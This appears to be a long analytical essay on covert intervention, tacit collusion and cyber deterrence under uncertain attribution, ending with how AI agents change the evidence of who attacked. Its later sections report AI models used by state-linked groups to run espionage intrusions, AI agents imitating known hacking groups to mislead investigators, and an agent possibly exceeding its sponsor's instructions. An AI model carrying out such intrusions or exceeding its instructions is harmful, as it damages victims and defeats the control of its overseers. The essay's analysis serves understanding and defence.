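American listeners soon recognised Russians among the enemy pilots. The witness in American Heritage heard Russians directing the battles as well as flying in them. By 1952 the US Air Force had firmer evidence from intercepted messages between the pilots and their ground controllers. According to the CIA's *Analysis reveals Soviet pilots engaged in 75 percent of Korean air combat* (1952), Soviet pilots flew at least three quarters of the MiG-15s that fought between March and May of that year. Chinese pilots flew about a tenth, and analysts could not identify the rest.

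In July 1952, intelligence analysts wrote in the U.S. State Department's *Communist Capabilities and Probable Courses of Action in Korea* that there were signs of "a de facto air war" between the UN and the Soviet Union. It is unclear when the White House first knew about this. Lineer found no date in declassified papers but thought late 1950 or early 1951 most likely.

Some officials had foreseen the political danger. John Davies of the State Department wrote that Moscow must realise it was playing with "the volatile fire of American democracy". Preble recounts that Paul Nitze, the department's head of policy planning, worried that hawks would push the United States into a wider war. Weathersby told American RadioWorks that Truman kept the secret so that Americans would not call for war with the Soviet Union.

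Lineer reconstructs Truman's options as publishing the evidence, leaving the matter alone or actively concealing it. Publication might have forced Truman to ask Congress for a declaration of war. Leaving the matter alone risked the same result whenever the news got out, so concealment was the safest way to keep the war confined to Korea. Lineer offers no record of a meeting where Truman weighed these options. The document he cites for the policy dates from November 1953, ten months after Truman left office, so it is better evidence of what Eisenhower's officials did.

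Eisenhower had campaigned against Truman's handling of the war, but he too kept quiet about the pilots. Before the UN debated the mistreatment of prisoners in December 1953, American officials prepared to accuse Soviet advisers of organising the North Korean invasion. One official noted that his colleagues were holding back the role of Soviet troops "for rebuttal purposes". They evidently thought they could break their silence if Moscow gave them cause. Thirty years later the US Air Force's official history still suggested that the pilots had been Chinese, and it was a Soviet military newspaper, *Krasnaya Zvezda*, that published an account of the fighting in 1989.

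### Carson's theory

Carson's argument concerns wars in which outside powers have taken sides but would all rather avoid large-scale escalation. By this he means a war that spreads across a region or further, or one in which major powers fight each other openly and in strength. Leaders can stumble into such a war if hawks at home push them to answer each provocation with a bigger one, or if either side misjudges whether the other still wants to keep the war limited.

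Covert intervention reduces pressure from hawks, because people who do not know about an attack cannot demand revenge for it. The rival government usually finds out, but it can stay silent and respond mildly, secretly or not at all. If it reveals the attack, its own hawks will press for retaliation, and it may lose control over how strongly it responds.

Secrecy also helps the two governments understand each other. Shulsky (2019), in a review also titled *Secret Wars*, points out that a covert intervener may have to send a smaller force with poorer weapons and supply it by awkward routes, and that it gets no public credit for standing by an ally. A rival that sees it accept these disadvantages can conclude that it wants to win but won't do whatever it takes. The rival shows similar restraint by not using the discovery as propaganda. A government that publicises a breach of a war's limits,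 by contrast, implies that it doesn't care much about those limits, Carson said in an interview (*Austin Carson*, E-International Relations, 2019).

Carson's earlier work with Yarhi-Milo treated covert aid as a sign of resolve. The two ideas are compatible, since an intervener can show both that it cares enough to fight and that it wants to avoid a larger war. In *Facing Off and Saving Face*, Carson (2015) borrows the sociologist Erving Goffman's comparison of social life to a theatre. The public sees a limited war on the stage. The rivals can both see backstage, where they break some of the limited war's rules and help each other hide it, which Carson calls tacit collusion.

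The American estimate of July 1952 is good evidence that one side could work out the limits the other had set itself from its behaviour, without any agreement. American analysts thought Moscow almost certainly believed that it could send more aircraft to North Korea and Manchuria without serious risk of a wider war, but they doubted that it believed the same about flights over UN-held territory.

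It is harder to show that American officials kept silent for fear that hawks would push to escalate the war, because they had other reasons for keeping quiet. Shulsky argues that a government shows weakness if it complains about an attack and then does little about it. News of Soviet pilots might also have frightened allies and Americans who already wanted to leave Korea. And publishing the evidence would have revealed to Moscow that the US Air Force was listening to Soviet ground controllers.

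Carson tested his theory on sixteen interventions in the Spanish Civil War, Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan. In twelve, governments acted as the theory predicts, and the records suggest that they did so for the reasons it gives. In Spain, for example, Nazi officials tracked Soviet involvement and adjusted their own covert role to avoid strengthening hawks in France and Britain.

Twelve out of sixteen is a good result, but Carson judged the fit himself, and he acknowledges that he looked at secrecy where it was most likely to appear. The records are also uneven. Dan Reiter, another contributor to Goddard's roundtable, notes that historians still have no reliable figures for Soviet troops or deaths in Vietnam. The test therefore supports the claim that fear of escalation often led to secrecy in wars of this kind, but it doesn't show how often rivals keep each other's secrets in general.

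### Knowing, and knowing that others know

The theory relies on the difference between many people knowing something and those people knowing that the others know it too. Suppose three senators each learn in a private briefing that Soviet pilots are killing Americans. A senator who demands retaliation gains 2 units of political credit if both of the others do too, but loses 3 if either stays silent, because he looks reckless. If he stays silent himself, he gets nothing. If he thinks there is an even chance that both of the others will speak, speaking is worth 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 3 = −0.5 to him, so he keeps quiet. He would need to put the chance above 60 per cent to speak.

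All three senators know about the pilots, which game theorists call mutual knowledge, but none knows that the others know. Telling each senator privately that the others had heard the same briefing would help only partly. He would still wonder whether they knew that he had been briefed, and so whether they expected him to speak.

Now suppose the president announces the news on television. It becomes common knowledge, meaning that all three senators know it, know that the others know it, know that the others know that they know it, and so on without end. The senators learn nothing new about the pilots, but each can now reasonably expect the others to speak. They might still all stay silent if each expected the others to, but a joint demand for retaliation has become much easier.

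This explains why a rival might keep quiet about something that many officials already know. It does not quite explain implausible deniability, where newspapers have reported the operation and everyone knows that everyone else has read the reports. In 2014, few people doubted that others had heard about the soldiers in Crimea. Yet an official admission would still have mattered, because it would have turned a reported event into an open challenge that other governments had to answer or be seen to accept. While the sponsor denies the act, a leader who prefers not to respond can say that the facts are in dispute, and his critics have no admission from the sponsor to quote against him.

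Carson adds that a sponsor that keeps denying an exposed operation shows that it still wants the conflict to stay limited. Winter-Levy cites the legal scholar Alexandra Perina, who argues that acts a state refuses to admit cannot count as evidence of the state practice from which customary international law develops. Even a denial that nobody believes can therefore stop a breach from becoming a precedent.

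### Israel's strike on Syria

In 2007 Israel kept an attack on Syria secret to make it easier for Syria not to retaliate. On the night of 5 September, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria that Israeli and American intelligence believed was a nuclear reactor close to completion. George W. Bush recalled in his memoir *Decision Points* (2010) that he suggested revealing the reactor afterwards, to isolate the Syrian government. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, asked for complete secrecy instead, because he did not want President Bashar al-Assad to feel forced to retaliate.

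Syria announced that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace and dropped munitions without causing damage. Assad later said that they had hit an unused military building. He already knew what Israel had destroyed, but if Israel had announced it, Syrians and other Arab governments would have learned that he had lost a secret and very valuable project. He would then have had to respond publicly or be seen not to. As it was, he could treat the raid as a minor incident, and Syria did not strike back.

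Olmert's reasoning fits Carson's logic closely, but his silence may not have been what prevented retaliation. Syria was much weaker militarily, and Assad had his own reason to say little, since he had not declared the reactor to international inspectors. Syria still did not retaliate after the United States published its intelligence in April 2008, though by then seven months had passed and the pressure to act had presumably faded. The case also falls outside Carson's theory, which he limits to sustained interventions in wars that could plausibly grow. He thinks other considerations often explain secrecy about isolated raids.

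### Objections

Schuessler finds a tension at the centre of Carson's theory. It requires large-scale escalation to be so harmful that every major power wants to avoid it, and so difficult to control that leaders will go to great lengths to prevent it. If everyone expects a disaster, it is odd that hawks remain influential, or that rivals struggle to convince each other of their restraint. Carson replies in Goddard's roundtable that leaders fear unintended escalation, in which each side retaliates and the steps add up. This seems right as far as it goes, since a war that nobody wants can still be hard to prevent.

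The reply does not fully answer Schuessler's other point, that rivals keep such secrets in wars they can accept losing. He would not expect them to do so in a war between the United States and China over Taiwan. The evidence on how much Korea mattered to Moscow is mixed. Nikita Khrushchev, who later led the Soviet Union, recalled that Stalin was resigned to having the Americans for neighbours if North Korea fell. But Lineer also cites a Soviet diplomat who said in 1969 that Moscow had been ready to send five divisions if UN forces looked likely to overrun the North. If the diplomat was right, the Soviet role in the air war may have stayed secret partly because the front hardly moved after 1951.

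Reiter asks why governments bother to disguise an intervention when the disguise fools nobody. They treat certain practices, such as calling soldiers "volunteers", as signs that an intervention is covert, and he thinks Carson doesn't explain where these conventions come from or why they work. China used that label in Korea for an army that American intelligence estimated at 680,000 men in July 1952. Reiter also points out that the military task can determine whether an intervention can be hidden. China wanted to drive UN forces off the peninsula, which a force small enough to hide could not have done.

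Carson accepts that large ground operations are hard to conceal but notes that governments can still deny them. He mostly agrees with Reiter about the fig leaf, and he suggests experiments on how people react to acts that a government denies. Sukin and Hedgecock have since run such experiments. The reasons given above for issuing a denial that won't be believed are plausible, but they rest largely on how governments behaved, with much less direct evidence of how anyone reacted.

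Jessica Weeks, who studies the domestic politics of war, doubts that secrecy serves democratic leaders so well. A president who intervenes secretly looks passive to the hawks he is worried about, and if the secret comes out, he also appears to have evaded the checks on his power. She notes that *Secret Wars* contains only one significant case of a democracy intervening covertly without also acting openly in the same war, namely American aid to the Afghan resistance from 1980.

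Carson concedes that he did not develop the idea that seeming inactive can hurt a leader. He thinks leaders can reduce this harm by combining open and secret operations, as President Lyndon Johnson did in Vietnam and Laos, or by briefing hawkish legislators behind closed doors. He rejects Weeks's suggestion that dictatorship may explain secrecy better than the risk of escalation does, pointing out that Hitler, Brezhnev and Truman all intervened covertly. His examples show that democracies also intervene covertly, but not that they do so as readily as dictatorships. Weeks's point about exposure probably applies more strongly to a leader who keeps a rival's secret. Truman would have found it very hard to explain to the families of dead airmen why he had kept the Soviet Union's secret.

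Preble questions whether the public is hawkish. The Bush administration initially concealed Iran's support for armed groups that were killing American soldiers in Iraq, then publicised it in 2007, and no great demand for war with Iran followed. This is a problem for Carson's account, although Americans were tired of the war in Iraq by then and may have reacted differently from the public of 1950. The case suggests that leaders can overestimate hawkish pressure. But leaders who do so will still keep quiet, so the case casts more doubt on whether collusion is necessary than on Carson's explanation of why governments collude.

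### How exposure can backfire

In *Doubling Down* (2021), Otto and Spaniel give a reason for silence that does not depend on hawks. In their formal model, a state secretly harms an opponent. The opponent finds out and must decide whether to tell the world. If exposed, a state that cares little about its goal will stop, to save face, but one that cares a great deal then has less reason to hold back and will intensify its effort. The opponent cannot be sure which kind of state it faces.

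Suppose, using invented numbers, that the opponent loses 3 if the action stays secret. If the opponent exposes it, the opponent loses nothing when the state is half-hearted but 8 when the state is determined. If *q* is the chance that the state is determined, the opponent's average loss from exposure is 8*q*, so it should expose the action only when 8*q* is less than 3, or *q* is below 37.5 per cent. An opponent who puts the chance at 20 per cent will go public, and one time in five it will regret doing so. An opponent who is fairly sure that the state is determined will keep the secret, even if it strongly dislikes the action.

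In the model, if the harm to the opponent from the secret action is 5 instead of 3, the threshold rises to 62.5 per cent and the opponent becomes more willing to expose it. Half-hearted states then have more to fear from being caught and may not try. More powerful covert methods can therefore lead to fewer covert operations, so better AI tools need not produce more of them.

In Korea, the Soviet air force accepted restrictions to keep its role secret. Exposure might have freed it from them, because Moscow would then have had less reason, apart from fear of war, to keep its pilots away from UN-held territory. But Carson admitted to E-International Relations that collusion creates a moral hazard, because a state that trusts its rival to keep quiet runs less risk and may intervene more readily. American silence probably helped keep the war limited, and it also let Soviet pilots go on shooting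 down Americans with few political consequences.

### What tacit collusion needs

Rivals can keep a secret only if few other people can reveal it. In the early 1950s, hardly anyone outside the governments involved could have proved who was flying the MiGs. Winter-Levy observes that commercial satellites, smartphones and private investigators now expose many operations that governments might prefer not to reveal. AI could make secrets even harder to keep by helping amateurs search images and leaked records that once took an intelligence agency to analyse.

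The rival also has to know who the sponsor is. Washington could draw conclusions from how carefully the pilots avoided UN territory because it knew Moscow had sent them. If many states and private groups used the same AI tools and left similar traces, a victim might not know who was showing restraint, or whether anyone was.

Rivals also need a limit that both can recognize. The Yalu River and the front line served this purpose well in Korea because it was clear whether a pilot had crossed them. Computer networks have few such lines, and a defender who finds an AI agent in a network may be unable to tell how far its sponsor meant it to go.

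Finally, each government needs enough control over its own forces to respect the limit. Control in Korea was imperfect. The Soviet commander complained of American "hunters" around his airfields near Dandong, on the Chinese side of the Yalu, which suggests that American pilots sometimes crossed a line as well. Both governments could overlook such breaches while they stayed small. An AI agent that exceeded its instructions could do more damage than its sponsor wanted, and the rival would have little way of knowing it was an accident.

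## Deterrence when the attacker may be misidentified

Deterrence works by threatening to punish an attacker, and the threat is weaker if the victim may not know whom to punish. Scholars have usually allowed for this by multiplying the punishment by the chance that it falls on the right culprit. If an attacker would lose 10 from retaliation and the victim has a 40 per cent chance of identifying it, the attacker's average loss is only 4. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) showed that uncertainty weakens deterrence further than this calculation suggests. A victim usually has several suspects, and how each of them behaves affects how guilty the others look, so a state cannot deter its rivals one at a time.

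### The model

The model has one defender and any number of potential attackers, of whom at most one gets an opportunity to attack at a time. An attacker gains an amount that only it knows by attacking, and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. It therefore attacks when the gain is larger than the resulting increase in its risk of retaliation.

The defender sees a signal rather than the attacker's identity. The signal stands for all the information the defender has about the incident, such as which systems the intruders chose and where their servers were. It is noisy because most signals could have come from more than one attacker, or from no attack at all.

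A defender can make three kinds of mistake, and Baliga and colleagues give a real case of each. It can miss an attack, as Iran did for more than a year while the Stuxnet program damaged its uranium centrifuges and its engineers suspected faulty parts. A defender can also raise a false alarm. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russians seemed to be breaking into its voter database, but the intruders were hackers whom the party's Michigan branch had hired to simulate a Russian attack. Finally, a defender can blame the wrong attacker. In 1998 the Pentagon traced a series of intrusions to Abu Dhabi, initially blamed Iraq and sent a strike team, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

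After each signal, the defender works out how likely each suspect is to be guilty. If the loss from punishing an innocent party is set at 1, the defender retaliates against a suspect when its gain from doing so is greater than the chance that the suspect is innocent. A defender whose gain is 0.25, for instance, retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure of the suspect's guilt.

The defender's confidence about who attacked depends partly on the evidence and partly on how often it expects each suspect to attack. That expectation depends in turn on how much punishment each suspect fears. Attribution in the model is therefore strategic as well as technical, and in a solution the attackers' choices and the defender's beliefs must be consistent with each other.

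### An invented example

Suppose a government has been attacked and, before looking at the evidence, thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that state A was responsible, a 30 per cent chance that state B was, and a 10 per cent chance that someone else was. Punishing the guilty state has a value of 1 to the government, and punishing an innocent one has a value of −3. If *p* is the chance that A is guilty, the average value of retaliating against A is *p* − 3(1 − *p*), or 4*p* − 3. This is positive only if *p* is above 75 per cent, so the government will not punish A on its initial 60 per cent suspicion alone.

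Investigators then find a clue that points to A. Such a clue appears with probability 0.8 when A is guilty and 0.1 when someone else is. By Bayes' rule, the chance that A is guilty is now

(0.6 × 0.8) ÷ (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.48 ÷ 0.52,

or about 92 per cent, and the government retaliates.

Now suppose imitation becomes easy. A often disguises its attacks as other people's, so the clue appears with a probability of only 0.5 when A is guilty. Others often leave A's traces, so it appears with a probability of 0.35 when A is innocent. The clue then raises suspicion of A to only about 68 per cent (0.30 ÷ 0.44). A is still by far the most likely culprit, but the government does not retaliate.

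If A loses 10 from retaliation, its average loss from attacking was 8 when the clue appeared four times in five. When the clue appears only half the time, that average falls to zero rather than 5, because the clue no longer leads to any retaliation. In the model itself, the loss falls more gradually because attackers don't know exactly how much the defender would gain from retaliating, and so can't be certain of escaping it.

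### Why one bold attacker encourages others

The model's most original result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others attack more too. For example, a clue of middling quality might appear with probability 0.6 when A is guilty and 0.2 otherwise. With the original suspicions of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, this clue makes A about 82 per cent likely to be guilty, and the government retaliates. If B then starts attacking about as often as A, the suspicions before any evidence become 45, 45 and 10 per cent, and the same clue makes A only about 71 per cent likely to be guilty. That is too low for the government to retaliate, so A can attack without fear of punishment, even though A has not changed its behaviour and the investigators are no worse at their work.

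A will presumably exploit this, but only up to a point. With this clue, the government retaliates if A accounts for more than half of all attacks. If the others together make 55 attacks for every 45 by A, A can raise its own number to 55, about a fifth more, before the clue is again enough for the government to retaliate. Attackers cannot all hide behind one another, because suspicion of each depends on its share of the attacks. If all of them doubled their attacks, each would look as guilty as before, or slightly more so, because a smaller proportion of alarms would be false. The model therefore has only one solution, whereas in many models of crime waves the same conditions can sustain either a little crime or a lot.

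A government makes a mistake if it always blames its worst enemy. Wolitzky said in MIT News' *A better kind of cybersecurity strategy* that if the United States retaliated against Russia and China after every cyberattack, it would give North Korea and Iran "impunity". Baliga and colleagues similarly criticize the Pentagon's 2018 cyber strategy for concentrating on Russia and China. In their view, threats are most useful against the attackers who respond to them most, or whose attacks are easiest to identify, and these aren't necessarily the most aggressive attackers.

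Baliga and colleagues cite cases as evidence that states behave this way. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea through North Korean internet addresses. Russian hackers also used Iranian tools to break into organisations in the Middle East. Baliga and colleagues think North Korea's and Iran's records made these attacks less risky for Russia and so helped to make it more aggressive. The cases show that Russia wanted to look like a state that others already suspected, but not that it would have attacked less if North Korea and Iran had behaved better.

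An extension of the model covers such false flags. In it, an attacker who can pose as others prefers to pose as a state that attacks often and whose attacks are easy to detect and recognise, for example because its methods are distinctive. A clue pointing to such a state is more convincing.

### When better attribution helps and when it backfires

Many improvements in attribution strengthen deterrence, though governments tend to assume that all of them do. In the model, reducing false alarms always helps, because the defender can then take each alarm more seriously. Detecting more attacks also helps if the defender can attribute the additional attacks at least as accurately as those it already detects.

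A defender can be better off missing an attack than detecting it but not knowing who did it. If American investigators often mistake teenage hackers for Iraqis, they may hesitate to act against a real Iraqi attack. They would be more confident about Iraq if they never noticed the teenagers, whom they were not going to retaliate against anyway. This matters for the argument in *Dark models* (Lee 2026) that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. Attacks that nobody notices would make China harder to deter. Attacks that look like another country's could do so too, and would also cast doubt on evidence of that country's own attacks, so it could attack more freely.

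Better detection weakens deterrence when the newly detected attacks are especially hard to attribute. In one illustration, Iran is the defender, Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers, and Iran retaliates when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of each country's attacks. The Israeli attacks it detects always look Israeli, while half of the detected Saudi attacks look Saudi and half look Israeli. Iran retaliates against whichever country the evidence points to, which deters some attacks by both.

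Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look like Saudi attacks. It can no longer trust evidence against Saudi Arabia, so it stops punishing Saudi Arabia, which begins to attack at every opportunity. More of the attacks that look Israeli are then really Saudi, so Iran loses confidence in evidence against Israel as well. In the end Iran never retaliates, and Israel and Saudi Arabia both attack whenever they can.

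Looking for conclusive evidence of who attacked can also weaken deterrence. Suppose the United States discovers a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. Investigators who find it can be sure who attacked, but those who don't have slightly more reason to think the alarm was false, even if the trail leads to North Korean servers. In the numerical version, the snippet turns up in only a quarter of attacks. The United States then retaliates on the older, weaker evidence in one third of cases instead of two thirds, and the probability that North Korea attacks rises from a quarter to a third.

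These harmful effects arise only if attackers know what the defender can detect. A defender that improves its detection secretly cannot end up worse off. But governments like to advertise such improvements. In 2012 Leon Panetta, the American secretary of defense, warned potential aggressors that the United States could locate them. Such warnings make sense if the improvement is of a helpful kind, but they could do harm if better detection has mostly revealed attacks whose source nobody can identify.

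### Deciding in advance

A defender who waits until after an attack to decide how to respond can no longer prevent it, so it will weigh only the gain from punishing against the risk of punishing the wrong party, and will retaliate too little to deter well. Baliga and colleagues find that a defender who can commit to a response beforehand, for instance through a military doctrine, faces fewer attacks from every potential attacker.

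The best doctrine can require a defender to retaliate less often after ambiguous signals than it would without a commitment. In one example, a defender that has made no commitment retaliates half the time, whether the signal is clear or ambiguous. Under the best commitment, it retaliates three quarters of the time after a clear signal and never after an ambiguous one. Firm punishment after clear signals deters many attacks, so a larger share of the remaining ambiguous signals are false alarms. This counts against proposals to hold a government responsible for every cyberattack that comes from its territory, since a server's location is rather weak evidence of who attacked.

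In the model, adding a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it. A defender who is unsure who attacked may use the milder weapon, which could be a quiet cyberattack, when it would otherwise have used the stronger one, and attackers will expect this. The model leaves out some obvious dangers of relying on destructive weapons, such as normalizing the first use of nuclear weapons.

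The effect of a threat also depends on what the attacker believes about the defender's strength. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) modeled a defender who can send signals about its ability to retaliate. Sometimes the signals deter the attacker, but in another solution of the model, the defender gains by luring the attacker into attacking more.

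### Whether the defender wants to punish

Baliga and colleagues assume that the defender gains from punishing a state it knows to be guilty and loses from punishing an innocent one. Some governments care less about guilt than this. When Islamic Jihad fired rockets from Gaza in 2008, Israel announced that it would hold Hamas accountable because Hamas governed the territory. In the invented example, if the loss from punishing the wrong party is only 1 instead of 3, the government needs to be only 50 per cent sure of guilt. It would then retaliate even on the evidence that imitation had made less reliable.

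In the model, a defender who is more willing to retaliate deters every attacker, but the model ends before an innocent victim of retaliation can respond. Baliga and colleagues suggest a version in which all states can attack one another. A wrongly punished state might then strike back and spread the conflict. Or it might not know who had hit it, and that uncertainty would keep the conflict from spreading.

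Other governments may not want to punish a state even when they know it is guilty. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, modelled a victim who decides whether to blame an attacker. An attacker that blame does not hurt always attacks, however good the victim's evidence. An attacker that blame does hurt, and that is certain to be blamed, still attacks if it gains more from the attack than it loses from the blame. They conclude that the victim rarely benefits from improving its attribution.

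The Stimson Center (2025), an American think tank, similarly sees cyber deterrence as mainly a matter of political resolve, because companies can help trace an attack but only governments can impose sanctions. This is a fair warning against treating deterrence as a technical problem. But Edwards and colleagues mostly consider a single suspect, so they leave out much of the value of good evidence, which also stops one attacker from hiding behind another when there are several suspects.

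Silence is sometimes better than retaliating or speaking out, as the secrecy over Soviet pilots in Korea showed. In the invented example, the government should retaliate only if 4*p* − 3 is greater than *s*, the value to it of staying silent. If *s* is 0.5, the government must be more than 87.5 per cent sure, so the middling clue that made A 82 per cent likely to be guilty is no longer enough. If *s* is more than 1, no evidence is enough, because punishing a state that is certainly guilty gains only 1. Truman was probably in this position in Korea.

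Public anger, by contrast, makes a government willing to retaliate on weaker evidence. If the penalty for doing nothing is 1, the government will retaliate when it is only 50 per cent sure who attacked. Edwards and colleagues think such pressure explains why the United States publicly blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee in 2016, although President Obama doubted that shaming would work.

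### A longer list of suspects

AI directly affects the model's assumption that the defender knows everyone who might have attacked it. A defender who leaves a capable suspect off the list will be too sure that one of the others is responsible, as the Pentagon was about Iraq in 1998. AI does not obviously change how much a government minds punishing the wrong state, or what it gains from silence.

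The list of possible attackers seems to be growing. The NCSC, Britain's cyber security agency, has judged it "highly likely" that the spread of AI tools will give more states and other groups the ability to break into computer systems. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports a similar warning from Google's threat analysts about attackers with few resources. Commercial intrusion tools are another cause. About a hundred states have already acquired them, according to British intelligence assessments described in SC Media UK's *State hackers eclipse criminal gangs in UK attacks*.

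Baliga and colleagues don't discuss AI, but their model suggests that deterrence would weaken if AI gave more groups the skill to attack. A group without that skill behaves like an attacker for whom attacking is never worthwhile. If AI gives it the skill, it becomes more aggressive, and the existing suspects become bolder because they look less guilty.

New suspects embolden attackers most when the evidence is already weak. Suppose newcomers add 30 attacks for every 100 that A, B and the others made before, and their attacks leave clues pointing to A as often as attacks by B and the others do. A's share of the attacks falls from 60 to 46 per cent. With the middling clue, A is now only 72 per cent likely to be guilty, so A escapes punishment. With the strong clue from the start of the example, A is still 87 per cent likely to be guilty. The newcomers would have to add about 120 attacks for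 every 100 before that clue was no longer enough to justify punishment.

AI could lengthen the list of possible attackers and weaken the evidence for identifying the right one. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had AI agents pose as known state hacking groups in simulated networks. In the successful intrusions, 55 to 80 per cent of the agents' techniques matched the published profile of the group they were imitating. The researchers, several of whom work for a security company, argue that individuals can now pass for states. Matching a published profile is easier than fooling an investigator who has other sources, so the experiment supports only the weaker claim that this kind of clue has become less reliable.

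Widespread imitation would also make the model harder to apply. Baliga and colleagues allow only one attacker to pose as others. If more attackers did so, they could settle on any of several states to copy, and the model would no longer have a single solution.

A section heading in *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) makes the much stronger claim that "confident attribution becomes impossible". In the invented example, this would be true only if clues were completely worthless, meaning that they were equally likely whoever was guilty. Suspicion of A would then stay at 60 per cent, and the government would punish nobody. If A's record were bad enough to put suspicion above 75 per cent without any evidence, the government would blame A for everything, and everyone else could attack freely. But even the clue that imitation had spoiled raised suspicion of A from 60 to 68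 per cent, which would be enough for a government with less to lose from a mistake.

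## How AI changes the evidence of who did it

Investigators can usually compare several clues: the servers an intruder used, the style of the code, the language of any notes, the hours of activity, and the intruder's habits, choice of victims and mistakes. Governments can also draw on informants and intercepted messages. An impostor therefore has to get many details right at once, and in 2018 a skilled group got one wrong.

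### False clues at the Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer knocked out the Games' website and the stadium's wireless network. Parts of its code resembled programs used by Lazarus, a hacking group that the United States links to North Korea, while other parts resembled the tools of Chinese groups. Security companies soon pointed to different countries.

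The best clue pointing to North Korea was a "Rich header", a record that Microsoft's programming tools leave in a finished program and that lists the versions of the tools that built it. The header in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from an older Lazarus program. Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, then noticed that the rest of Olympic Destroyer could not have been built with tools as old as those listed, which meant somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program. Few people outside the security industry had heard of Rich headers, so the forgers evidently expected specialists to examine their work.

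Proving the forgery weakened the case against North Korea, but it took other evidence to show who was responsible. Researchers linked servers used to prepare the attack to earlier Russian operations, and about two weeks after the ceremony unnamed American officials blamed Russian military intelligence in the press. In 2020 the United States charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. The forgers had disguised the program much better than the rest of the operation.

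AI makes this kind of disguise easier. The agents that Balassone and colleagues tested could already reproduce much of a known group's published methods. A forger could also ask a model to look for contradictions like the one Kaspersky found, though investigators can use a model to look for them too.

### The reported intrusions

Since late 2025, companies have described several intrusions in which AI agents carried out most of the operation. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company considers Chinese state-sponsored used Anthropic's Claude models for spying. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, adds a Russian espionage campaign and a group in Changsha, China. The Israeli security firm Dream described an intrusion into Taiwanese government systems. CrowdStrike's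 *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes how a group that the American security company links to China used ARTEX, a program that coordinates teams of AI agents in testing networks for weaknesses.

| Campaign | Scale | What people did | Published clues | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude campaign, September 2025 | About 30 targets, a few of them breached | Approved key steps, while Claude did 80–90% of the work | Few beyond Anthropic's own conclusion | Outsiders cannot check the attribution |
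| Taiwan, July 2026 | 21 government systems mapped, at least 85 accounts compromised | Very little, according to Dream | Simplified Chinese in the intruders' files | Group, sponsor and AI model all unknown |
| Vapor Panda, October 2026 | Over 200 targets, in at least 14 countries, in 11 days | Gave the agents orders at decision points | Known malware, orders in Chinese, choice of targets | No government confirmation |
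| Russian campaign, reported September 2026 | More than 20 organisations | Refined the automated routines | Russian-speaking operator, methods, targets | Link to a known group is only "consistent with" public reporting |
| Changsha group, reported September 2026 | About 50 organisations | Directed several teams of agents | Identities of two operators | Whom they worked for, if anyone |

Headlines put the number of organisations compromised by Vapor Panda at about 140. Kapko (2026), in *China-backed threat group used agentic AI pentesting tool*, traces this figure to CrowdStrike's estimate that about 70 per cent of the targets were confirmed victims or cases where it had moderate confidence that the intruders had got in. According to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026), CrowdStrike confirmed what the intruders did after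 getting in at only nine organisations, so only those nine cases are firmly established, though the higher figure could also be right.

The speed is less open to dispute. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Kapko that over the past fifteen years human intruders had typically entered up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could exceed 1,500. People still chose the targets and intervened when they wanted something in particular. Most of these campaigns are therefore better described as a few people supervising a lot of machine work than as AI acting alone.

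The Taiwan case comes closest to the second description and has the weakest attribution. Lee recounts that the intruders' agents worked for four days and took more than 2,500 personnel records. Dream recovered an archive of the intruders' files but named neither a group nor the victim. TechRadar's *World-first autonomous end-to-end AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers* reports that documents in the archive contained Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China, while the stolen data was in the Traditional Chinese of Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau. The scripts are good evidence of the victim's identity but rather poor evidence of the attacker's, since Singapore also uses Simplified Chinese and any current AI model can write it. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* reports that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs confirmed the attack on 13 August without publicly blaming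 a state.

All these accounts come from companies that sell AI models or security products and have seen much more evidence than they have published. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026) notes that neither CrowdStrike's account nor the press coverage of it cites confirmation from a government or a victim. The Russian case has some corroboration. Anthropic recognised one of the group's methods in a report that Microsoft had published in July 2026, so two companies with access to different evidence had seen the same method. This supports the description of the attack more than the attribution to Russia.

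### What happens to each clue

Servers remain useful evidence because AI agents, however much of an intrusion they carry out, have to connect from machines that someone has rented, borrowed or stolen. The Russian group automated acquiring and setting up its servers, which makes it easier to abandon them before investigators can connect one operation with the next. But AI agents also need a machine to coordinate them, which gives investigators a new kind of evidence to look for. In the Vapor Panda case, CrowdStrike traced attacks on organisations in at least 14 countries to a single coordinating machine.

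Code style loses more of its value as evidence. Programmers have preferences and reuse their own work, so investigators can often match a new program with an old one. When a model writes the code, many of the stylistic choices come from the model instead. The Russian group's agents also watched for security products that recognised its malware, and rebuilt the malware until those products no longer detected it. Investigators may therefore find that one of such a group's programs resembles a stranger's program more than it resembles another of the group's own.

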